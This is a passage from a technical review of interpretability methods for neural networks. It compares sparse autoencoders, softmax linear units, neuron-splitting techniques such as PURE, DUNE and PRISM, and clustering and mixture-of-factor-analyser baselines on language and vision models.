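Yun and colleagues identified most atoms from their top examples, a practice that Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that same year to be unreliable for BERT. Yun and colleagues also wrote test sentences for one atom, which responded to strings of adjectives. Its weight was 9.5 on a sentence from a glowing album review, 8.2 when they replaced the praise with negative adjectives, 6.2 with neutral ones, and zero on an unrelated sentence.

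### Why more atoms than units?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues described neurons that mix features as an obstacle to tracing a network's computation. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed why changing the axes might not separate those features. Their tiny network stored five features in two dimensions, so there were too few axes to give each feature its own.

This gave researchers a new reason to use sparse dictionaries, which can have more atoms than units. But Elhage and colleagues also considered building networks without superposition in the first place, and that was what many of the same researchers tried in 2022 with softmax linear units. These multiply each unit's value by its share of a softmax over the whole layer:

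$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

If four units have the values (4, 0, 0, 0), the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A vector of the same length spread evenly over the units, (2, 2, 2, 2), shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This favors giving a feature its own unit.

More units became interpretable, including one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. But in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues concluded that the change may have made the remaining units even harder to interpret. Features without their own unit were still in the layer, mixed more tightly than before.

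Anthropic's researchers then trained networks in which only one unit could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, yet the units still mixed features. Bricken and colleagues explain why using the example of a single unit that is either on or off. Each input has exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and that feature determines the next word.

- If the unit responds only to A, the network is certain of the next word a quarter of the time and has to guess among three words otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
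- If the unit responds to both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words. Its average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The mixed unit gives the lower loss, so training tends to produce it. Developers train language models with this kind of loss, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that redesigning the network could not fully prevent mixing. The remaining option was to separate the features after training.

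### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation vector x into a list of latents f, usually longer than x, and then tries to rebuild x from the list. In Bricken and colleagues' version,

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of W_e is a direction to look for, and the bias b_e sets how far x must extend in that direction before the latent switches on. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of W_d is an atom, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the atoms, each multiplied by its latent, plus a constant vector b_d. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

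$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases the loss for every active latent, which encourages the autoencoder to use few of them. The atoms must have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the latents smaller and the atoms longer.

The penalty also makes the latents too small. If a latent with value f has to reproduce the number 2 and λ is 1, the loss (2 − f)² + f is lowest at f = 1.5.

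Computing the latents in one step makes the encoder less accurate than ordinary sparse coding. In the two-unit layer with cat, car and tree, the correct amount of "cat" in a vector (x₁, x₂) is x₂/0.6 if the other feature in the image is a tree, but 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ if it is a car. Each latent computes only one weighted sum, so it can't use both formulas. Sparse coding can handle both cases because it compares different combinations of atoms.

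Bricken and colleagues had two reasons for choosing the autoencoder, the weaker method. It can handle billions of vectors, and they had found that standard dictionary learning methods overfitted. They also worried that a full search might recover features that the network itself can't access. An autoencoder's encoder closely resembles a layer of the network, so the network should be able to access roughly what the encoder detects. This second reason is a plausible argument rather than a finding.

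The method wasn't entirely new to language research. Subramanian and colleagues had trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2018.

### Recovering planted features

An autoencoder might reconstruct vectors well from the wrong directions. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether it would find the right ones in a December 2022 report, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture was an AI safety company. Sharkey had also co-written the paper on polytopes, which ended by suggesting a large dictionary.

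They generated artificial activation vectors from random directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions and only a few active at a time. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. To score a dictionary, they matched each true direction t_g with the most similar learned atom d_k and averaged the cosines over all G true directions:

$$\text{mean max cosine similarity} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_k\,\cos(t_g, d_k).$$

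The researchers were slightly surprised that the autoencoder recovered nearly all the directions. The method worked across an almost tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. But when the penalty was too small, the autoencoder reproduced the vectors well using the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error didn't guarantee that it had found the right ones.

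Real networks have no known true directions to check a dictionary against, so the researchers looked for indirect signs that a dictionary was correct. One sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, which would be unlikely if they were wrong, since there are many ways to be wrong. On a small six-layer transformer, dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different atoms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether any of them were correct. Sharkey later said he strongly suspected that these autoencoders hadn't been trained for long enough. He also regretted publishing a very tentative estimate that the model stored more than 100,000 features in a space of 256 dimensions, because readers had given it too much weight.

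The artificial data was designed to meet the assumptions of sparse coding, so the test shows that an autoencoder can find sparse directions if they exist, but not that a language model's activations are built from them. The Conjecture researchers wrote that activations might not fit those assumptions, and listed this as one possible reason for the poor results on the real model. They suggested that a feature might be better described by a distribution over directions than by a single direction. A von Mises-Fisher mixture consists of such distributions, but they didn't propose fitting one.

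The method was simple enough for others to try quickly. By June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* had reproduced the result on artificial data and released code, because the original code was proprietary.

### Pythia: better than other axes, at least in early layers

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Sharkey supervised the project. The team mainly studied the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to. In the smallest model they used, this vector has 512 numbers per token. Their main comparison used dictionaries with twice as many latents, or 1,024.

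They scored interpretability with a procedure that other language models carried out:

1. GPT-4 reads five of the 20 text fragments that activate a latent most and writes an explanation of what it responds to.
2. GPT-3.5 uses the explanation to predict the latent's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
3. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is the latent's score.

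The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, the last for "legal terms and court case references". In the early layers, though, the latents were on average far easier to explain than the stream's own coordinates, random directions, or the directions found by principal component analysis or independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are as far as possible from a bell curve.

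The latents' advantage shrank in later layers. In layer 4, they were only about as interpretable as ICA directions, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues had run ICA on only about four million vectors because it was slow, while they trained the autoencoders on 5 to 50 million. A strong result for ICA makes sense, because a feature that is usually absent and occasionally strong has a distribution unlike a bell curve. ICA can therefore find some sparse features without an explicit sparsity penalty, but no more than there are dimensions.

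The residual stream's coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, so outscoring them was an undemanding test. This fits earlier findings by Bolukbasi and colleagues in BERT and by Godfrey and colleagues in vision networks without a ReLU at the layer's output.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected the model's predictions. They used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". In a second version of each sentence, another name replaced "Bob". The researchers copied the values of a few latents from the second version into the first and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the second. Changing a few latents brought the predictions closer than changing the same number of principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lacked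 this advantage, which is direct evidence that sparsity helps.

The reconstructions left out a lot. Replacing the real vectors in layer 2 with reconstructed ones raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. The method also worked less well on the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Many latents there were "dead", meaning they never activated. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as the layer had units, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to interpret, so there were fewer working latents than units.

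### A one-layer model and 4,096 latents

A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published a much more detailed study of a much smaller model, a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 units. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents closely. They periodically reset dead latents to match vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly, so that fewer would stay dead. In the end, 168 of the 4,096 latents were dead and another 292 almost never activated.

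One of the researchers then scored a sample of 162 latents and units on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which was which. The examples came from the whole range of activations, as in La Rosa and colleagues' work on vision units, because the strongest activations alone can hide a mixture of features. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for units, meaning the researcher couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical unit.

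Latents also scored higher than units in two automated tests. In the first, Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent or unit and used it to predict activations. Its predictions were significantly better for latents. In the second, Claude used the explanations to judge which tokens each latent or unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for units, compared with 50% for random guessing.

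One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training text. Arabic accounted for 81% of the tokens that activated this latent, 98% of those that activated it strongly, and 25% of those that activated it most weakly. When the researchers switched the latent off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part, so anyone examining the model one neuron at a time would have missed the feature.

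The latents were also fairly reproducible. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start and looked for each latent's closest match there. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for units.

Larger dictionaries captured more of what the layer does. The reconstructions preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text with 4,096 latents, and 94.5% with 131,072 latents and the same penalty.

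The researchers also checked whether the latents reflected what the model had learned or only patterns in the text. They shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on its activations. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. This control came into dispute when *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar quality scores for autoencoders trained on random models and on trained ones.

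Bricken and colleagues called applying the method to larger models one of the most important next steps, but warned that a dictionary 100 times as large as a 10,000-unit layer would need about 20 billion parameters. In May 2024, Anthropic took that step with Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. It trained autoencoders with about one million, four million and 34 million latents on the model's middle layer. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in several languages and in pictures. The work made it hard to argue that the method worked only on toy models.

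### Which alternatives did they test?

By then, sparse autoencoders had become the usual way to separate mixed features. The founding works had compared them with the following:

| Work | Compared with | Any clustering or mixture model? |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, artificial data | The true directions | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues, interpretability | Single coordinates, random directions, principal components, ICA | No |
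| Cunningham and colleagues, effect on the model | Principal components, a dictionary without a sparsity penalty | No |
| Bricken and colleagues | Single units, the same model with shuffled weights | No |

A clustering baseline would have been easy to add. Each token can be scored against a cluster, for example by how close its vector is to the centre, and GPT-4 could have explained those scores just as it explained a latent's activations. Dalvi and colleagues had published their thousand clusters of BERT's word vectors the year before. Bricken and colleagues' review of earlier work does mention one related model, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and which Panigrahi and colleagues had applied to word embeddings.

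The direct comparisons show only that sparse directions are easier to interpret than single units, and usually easier than directions chosen by other methods. This is a narrower claim than the one that became popular. Except for random directions, all the alternatives could give no more directions than the layer has dimensions. None of the comparisons included clustering, the main earlier approach without that limit.

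The case against clustering, that it needs a separate cluster for every combination of features, was therefore theoretical. Its strength depends on how many combinations actually occur in a model's activations, which none of these studies measured. The experiment without a sparsity penalty doesn't show that clustering is worse either, because it found only that a few active atoms are better than many, and clustering uses just one.

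Elhage and colleagues' work on small networks also gave a theoretical reason to use more atoms than units. The evidence from real models was mixed. Cunningham and colleagues found that individual latents were about as interpretable in dictionaries with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions as in larger ones. Yun and colleagues may have seen something similar with BERT. Bricken and colleagues describe the BERT dictionary as having fewer atoms than dimensions, although Yun and colleagues call such dictionaries typically overcomplete, meaning that they have more. Extra atoms clearly improved the reconstructions, as the rise from 79% to 94.5% shows, but they weren't what made individual latents easy to interpret.

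Large dictionaries also behaved more like clusterings than the theory suggested. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and larger ones had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. Sparse coding was supposed to avoid this by adding a latent for "the" to a separate latent for physics.

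Bricken and colleagues offered two explanations for why a single latent represented "the" in physics texts. The sparsity penalty may favour one active latent over two, in which case a better method would find separate features for "the" and for physics. Or the model itself may represent the combination as one feature, because this predicts the nouns that follow "the" in a physics text more precisely than adding a general prediction for "the" to a general prediction for physics. They thought the second explanation was at least partly right. If so, some combinations are features in their own right, as Black and colleagues had suggested when they defended clustering.

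## Splitting single neurons alongside sparse autoencoders, 2023–2025

While sparse autoencoders were becoming standard, other researchers kept splitting neurons one at a time. Many followed the outline of Nguyen and colleagues' multifaceted feature visualization, which collects the inputs that excite a neuron most, describes each one by a vector, and clusters the vectors. The main technical change after 2023 was the choice of vector. If the vector describes a whole picture, two pictures can end up in different clusters for reasons unrelated to the neuron.

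### Peacocks and vans

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, clustered the activation vectors of the neuron's own layer. They used a late layer of the image classifier Inception V3, which has 2,048 units, and 130 ImageNet photographs per class. The method has four steps:

1. Average each unit over all positions in the image, and take the 100 images with the highest value for the chosen neuron.
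2. Merge similar images from the bottom up, and stop when the next merge would exceed a distance threshold. The number of groups left is the number of clusters.
3. Run k-means with that number of clusters, then remove outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images.
4. Average the activation vectors in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length one. This is the cluster's "concept vector".

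Neuron 5 responded most to peacocks and vans, and the method returned one concept vector for each. A concept vector is a direction in the whole layer's activation space, so researchers can look for other images whose activations lie along it or synthesise an image for it. They synthesised images for neuron 35, which responded to apples and sports. The image for the neuron itself was unrecognisable. The image for one concept vector showed round shapes with a dip for the stem, and the image for the other showed large green squares like playing fields.

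The threshold replaces Nguyen and colleagues' fixed ten clusters, but someone still has to choose it. At 15, neuron 35 had three clusters, one of which contained only three net-like images and was too small to keep. Between about 16 and 28, it had two. Neuron 1, which responded to underwater scenes, had separate clusters for scuba divers and for general scenes such as coral at thresholds of about 14 to 17, and a single cluster above that. A threshold of 20 would therefore separate neuron 35's apples from its sports but keep neuron 1's underwater scenes together, while 15 would split both neurons. The distance at which two groups merge is more informative than the number of clusters because it gives some idea of how different the groups are.

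Eight people, three of them experts, tested concepts from the first eight neurons. They always found the image that didn't belong, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The odd image came from another concept found for the same neuron, so the task could be easy, such as finding an apple among football pitches. O'Mahony and colleagues also showed that the images in a cluster lie much closer to its concept vector than to the neuron's own direction. This is weak evidence, because the vector is the average of those images.

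### Clustering what feeds the neuron

A layer's activation vector reflects everything in the picture. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top photographs also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the activations of other neurons in the layer. This makes the photographs' vectors less similar, even though this neuron responds to the same feature in each.

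They therefore clustered the contributions that the neuron receives from the layer below. For neuron k and a lower unit i with activation a_i, the contribution is

$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i},$$

the lower unit's activation times the effect of a small change in it. If one group of lower units drives the neuron when it responds to dogs and another when it responds to mazes, the two kinds of image will have different lists of contributions even if the neuron's activation is the same. Each cluster centre represents a "virtual" neuron, and a new image belongs to the one with the nearest centre.

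Dreyer and colleagues tested this on the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, using each neuron's top 100 images. They cropped each image to the part relevant to the neuron, computed a CLIP vector for the crop, and compared distances within and between clusters. PURE separated the images better than clustering activation vectors did in all three networks, for every cluster count from two to five. It did almost as well as clustering the cropped images directly with DINOv2, a strong vision model, which the researchers treated as the ideal visual separation.

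The method separated printed letters from orcas in one neuron, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs in another. But according to the CLIP distances, only a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons gained much from being split, and Dreyer and colleagues concluded that most neurons have roughly one meaning. O'Mahony and colleagues had found some mixing in most of the neurons they analysed, but the two findings are hard to compare because O'Mahony and colleagues used a different network and had no fixed standard for what counts as mixed.

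CLIP is also an imperfect way to judge the results. Neuron 271 seemed to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates dogs from windmills, so a method that correctly kept them together would get a worse score. PURE itself made mistakes when many of the top images came from one class. For a neuron that responded to lacewings, the lacewing photographs were so similar that they formed one cluster and all the other images formed the second.

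### Multiplying the input by the weights

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, used a similar quantity for language models. A neuron in an MLP layer multiplies each number in its input h by a weight, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function. Foote keeps the products separate instead of adding them:

$$e = h \odot w ,$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose a neuron has the weights (2, 2, 0) and three texts excite it:

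| Text | Input h | Neuron embedding e | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 4) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |
| B | (0, 3, 4) | (0, 6, 0) | 6 |
| C | (3, 0, −4) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |

The sum doesn't distinguish the texts. Foote measures distance as one minus the cosine similarity and uses a threshold of 0.5. The distance between the inputs is 0.36 for A and B and 1.28 for A and C, so clustering the inputs would group A with B, even though they are similar only in the third number, which has no effect on this neuron. The distance between the embeddings is 1 for A and B and 0 for A and C, so clustering the embeddings groups A with C, which excites the neuron through the same input.

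PURE's formula gives the same products here, apart from a factor common to all the entries, because the derivative of the sum with respect to each input is that input's weight. A positive common factor doesn't change cosine similarity.

Foote ran 10,000 web texts through GPT-2 small and, for each neuron, kept the first 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation, instead of the 100 highest, to catch a wider range of behaviour. One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events and were close together in the tree. Another neuron showed one behaviour almost 50 times as often as a second, so someone who read ten random examples would miss the rarer one about 80% of the time.

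Across all neurons, the median distance within clusters was 0.21 for embeddings and 0.31 for raw inputs, and the distance between clusters was 0.73 for embeddings and 0.63 for raw inputs. Foote took this to mean that clusters of embeddings contain fewer errors. But each set of clusters was measured with its own distances, and multiplying by the weights changes those distances, so the embeddings' tighter clusters are not necessarily more accurate.

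Foote also used the embeddings to train a sparse autoencoder, penalizing latents whose embeddings varied from input to input. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, this cut the share of dead latents from 23.8% to 3.7%, but it also made the reconstructions worse. Replacing the real activations with them lowered the network's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for an ordinary autoencoder.

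### Rewiring the neuron

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, split the neuron itself, whereas a virtual neuron is only a way to sort inputs. They looked for channels in ResNet-50's penultimate layer that mattered to at least two classes and, for each class, averaged the contributions from the layer below. They counted a channel as mixed if the two averages had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Channel 1660, which responded to digital clocks and cauliflowers, had a cosine similarity of 0.47.

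They then replaced the channel with three new ones. Suppose its value is c + f + s, where c comes from connections that matter mainly for clocks, f from those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and s from the rest. One new channel computes c + s, another f + s, and a third only s. The network adds the first two and subtracts the third, which gives

$$(c+s)+(f+s)-s = c+f+s .$$

The result equals the original value, so the network's output doesn't change. Because the new channels are real parts of the network, researchers can synthesise images for them in the usual way.

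Averaged over all the mixed channels, the new channels' activations on images of their own class were 114% and 125% of the original channel's. On images of the other class they were −9% and −21%. The third channel's activation was close to zero. Values above 100% mean that the deleted connections had been reducing the activation. The test used new images, but only from the two classes that defined the split, so it didn't check whether the new channels also respond to anything else. The method also requires class labels and separates two meanings at a time.

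A year later, most of the same researchers removed these restrictions in *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026). *DUNE* clusters the same products as Foote, using an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. It then divides each of the neuron's weights among the new subunits, which always add up to the original neuron. A weight goes to the subunit or subunits for which it clearly matters most, or is split equally among all of them if none stands out.

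They compared DUNE with seven types of sparse autoencoder on DINOv2. One test measured how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation over a set of images. DUNE's subunits scored 34.1, the best autoencoder 33.0 and the original neurons 10.5. Dividing the weights at random also preserves the network's output exactly, but it did much worse on every measure of interpretability, so much of the gain comes from the clustering. Three AI models that compared sets of top images judged DUNE's subunits better than the features of every autoencoder, but worse than those from a form of matrix factorisation.

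### Five descriptions for one neuron

Kopf and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each language-model neuron five verbal descriptions instead of the usual one. They take 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by the neuron's average activation and compute a vector for each with a separate text model. K-means groups these vectors into five clusters, and the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each cluster from the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. The clusters therefore depend on what the texts are about, not on how the neuron processes them. If the five descriptions are similar, the neuron probably has one meaning.

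To test a description, the researchers generated text that fits it and compared the neuron's activations on that text with those on ordinary text. The score is the chance that the generated text activates the neuron more, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For sparse autoencoders, they tested latents in the same way:

| Described units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of the five | Competing single description |
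|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five descriptions has an unfair advantage over a single one. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, so the 0.85 should be compared with 0.65 rather than 0.5. That is still a clear improvement, but the average description was about as good as the single description from a competing method.

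Kopf and colleagues concluded that neurons can be interpreted more reliably than latents. They may have found this partly because they selected excerpts by their average activation over 512 tokens. A latent that responds strongly to only one token in an excerpt has a low average, so the method may overlook its best examples.

PRISM uses a fixed number of clusters, so it can't measure how many meanings a neuron has. Liu and colleagues' NeuronScope clusters the parts of an explanation instead of the texts. With it, they found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, but 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They caution that the clusters may depend on the quality and diversity of the activation samples.

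K-means also returns clusters when the data has none. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to correct for this in ResNet-50. They clustered the CLIP vectors of each neuron's 50 top image patches and compared three scores with what chance would produce. The scores measured how well separated the clusters were, how well they matched class labels, and how clearly CLIP could name them. The correction for class labels is sound, because it shuffles the cluster assignments. For separation, however, Gupta and Kumar rotated all the vectors together, which preserves the distances between them and therefore the clusters, so this comparison can't show whether the clusters arose by chance.

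### One range of activation per concept

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, split a neuron by how strongly it is active, as La Rosa and colleagues had done with vision units in their clustered compositional explanations. They started from labelled texts instead of clustering the activations. For each concept, such as sports news, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neuron's activation and assigned the concept the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ. Each concept's activations roughly followed a bell curve, so this range contains nearly all of them.

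To test the ranges, they tried to make a model fail on one concept without affecting the others. They selected the 50% of units in a late layer of GPT-2, or 30% in Llama-3.2-3B, that were most active for the target concept. They then set these units to zero, either always or only when their activation was in the target's range. These are the losses of accuracy in percentage points, for news in four topics and encyclopedia articles in 14 categories:

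| Model and texts | Target, always zero | Target, range only | Other concepts, always zero | Other concepts, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges damaged the target concept almost as much and the other concepts less. It also did less harm to the model's general ability to predict text. For Llama and news, perplexity rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with ranges and to 12.8 when the units were always set to zero.

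Llama nevertheless lost about half or more of its accuracy on the other concepts, which suggests that the ranges overlap a lot. A range this wide includes many neighbouring activations, although Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited. If two concepts have means two standard deviations apart and equal spread, the range for one contains 69% of the activations for the other. A narrower range would include fewer of these but miss more of the target concept's activations. Clustering a neuron's inputs avoids this trade-off because it can separate concepts even when they produce the same activation.

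### Features spread over many neurons

Splitting neurons, unlike training a sparse autoencoder, explains parts that the network already has, so researchers can directly study what a particular neuron does or what removing it would affect. It also avoids training a large dictionary, and the rewiring methods leave no reconstruction error.

Most of these methods share the weakness of top examples that Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated in BERT, where a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. Using more examples helps. Foote included examples with activations as low as 75% of the maximum, and Bağcı and colleagues used 400,000 image positions per neuron in their illustrated examples. But a rare feature can still be missing from the data or have too few examples to form its own cluster.

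Methods that start from a neuron's top examples miss features spread thinly over many neurons, even when they use more examples. If a feature's direction has length one and is divided equally among 100 units, the feature at full strength raises each unit by 0.1, while a feature with its own unit raises that unit by 1. The thinly spread feature will therefore rarely appear among any unit's top examples. O'Mahony and colleagues' concept vectors combine many units, but they too start from one neuron's top images. Foote acknowledges that missing such features is a significant limitation. A sparse autoencoder can find them because each latent adds up evidence from the whole layer. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script that had no close counterpart among single neurons.

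The opposite problem occurs when several neurons respond to the same feature. Each neuron is split separately, so the layer can end up with many pieces for "dog" and no record that they belong together. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and suggest removing strongly correlated pieces, but the remaining pieces would then no longer add up exactly to the original neurons. Clustering each word's contexts separately also failed to link matching senses of different words, a problem that Arora and colleagues' shared dictionary solved.

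## Clustering, mixtures and sparse autoencoders compared on the same models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with clustering on several language models, first using plain k-means and then a more flexible mixture model. The studies that established SAEs had not included this comparison.

### One cluster per token

The first test was a weekend experiment on Pythia-70M, a small model that represents each token with 512 numbers. The researcher compared published results for SAEs with about 4,000 and 16,000 latents to k-means run on the same layers with the same numbers of clusters. K-means assigns each token to one cluster, while an SAE represents it as a sum of many latents.

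The score was the share of variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction of vector xᵢ and x̄ is the mean of all the vectors. K-means explained 72% to 87%. The simplest type of SAE did about as well, and better types often exceeded 90%.

The first version of these results gave k-means higher scores. It reported that k-means explained up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents per token could match. Other researchers got lower scores when they tried to reproduce this, and found that the k-means calculation used a different definition of variance explained than the SAE calculation. Correcting it lowered the k-means scores by 3 to 8 percentage points. One of these researchers also tested GPT-2, where 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance and an SAE with 32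 active latents per token explained about 95%.

The researcher who ran the original experiment concluded that it was not evidence for or against SAEs. On a quick look, each cluster seemed to have a single meaning, much like an SAE latent. Another researcher had earlier proposed a clustering baseline, including bottom-up and probabilistic versions. A sceptic replied that small models mostly represent the current token, which suits a method that assigns each token to one cluster, and that larger models might need several clusters at once.

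### Why variance explained settles little

The same researcher tentatively reported that k-means also explained 70% to 85% of the variance in random data, but hadn't checked the code. If that result is right, k-means can score high even when the data has no clusters.

But the 70% score can only be right for some kinds of random data. Naming one of 16,000 clusters conveys about 14 bits of information. If Gaussian data vary equally in all 512 directions, information theory limits the variance that 14 bits can explain to 1 − 2^(−2×14/512), or about 4%. A score of 70% is possible only if a few directions account for most of the variance. K-means can then divide the data finely along those directions and ignore the others.

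Language models' activations are uneven in this way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. The cause is a few extremely large values that occur at a few positions and help control where the model's attention goes. The two lowest shares, 70% and 78%, were both in Gemma models, so the share in Pythia-70M, which was also among the ten, was above 78%. K-means explained about 78% in total. Much of the k-means score may therefore reflect one direction, although the two measurements used different text and the share can depend heavily on whether the first token is included. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving that token out reduced the share from 97% to 3%.

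SAE scores have the same problem. If the dominant direction carries a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of all variance} \approx (1-w)\times\text{unexplained share of the rest}.$$

If one dominant direction holds 80% of the variance (w = 0.8), an SAE that captures it but misses half of the rest still explains 90% of the total. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. With 64 active latents, their standard SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of this remainder across the models tested. These SAEs did better than principal component analysis with 64 components, so sparse dictionaries capture something that a few fixed axes can't. Delisle and Tan didn't include k-means in this comparison.

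### A centre with its own directions

K-means has another handicap, which is that it treats every vector in a cluster as identical. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, removed it with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a model from the 1990s that they believe nobody had applied to language models before. Each component k has a centre μ_k and a table W_k whose columns are a few directions of variation:

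$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),\quad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Psi).$$

The vector z records where x lies within the component, and ε is noise, with a separate variance for each coordinate. The component is therefore a Gaussian with covariance W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ, stretched along its own directions. As in any mixture, responsibilities assign a vector to components. The best estimate of its position within component k is

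$$\hat{z}_k = (I+W_k^{\top}\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}\,W_k^{\top}\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k).$$

Suppose a component has centre (4, 2), one direction (2, 1) and noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The vector (6, 3) is offset from the centre by (2, 1), so the formula gives ẑ = 5/(1 + 5) ≈ 0.83. The reconstruction is (4, 2) + 0.83 × (2, 1) ≈ (5.67, 2.83), with a squared error of 0.14. K-means with the same centre would reconstruct the vector as (4, 2), with a squared error of 5. One component can therefore cover a feature at many strengths.

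Rotating the columns of W_k leaves the covariance unchanged, so the individual columns have no fixed meaning and only the small subspace they span is well defined.

Shafran and colleagues fitted MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, at layers about a third and two thirds of the way through each model. Every component had ten directions. They started from k-means centres, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent on 100 million token vectors. An MFA with 8,000 components stores 88,000 vectors (8,000 centres and 80,000 directions), compared with about 65,000 latents in the dictionary they used for Gemma.

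Some components were narrow and covered a single word, such as "National", with directions that separated its uses in sports leagues, government committees and historic registers. Others covered a broad topic, such as genres of film and fiction. Gemma's components were more often narrow, while Llama's were mostly broad, even when there were 32,000 of them. This partly answers the sceptic, because single clusters in Llama, the larger model, represented topics as well as tokens.

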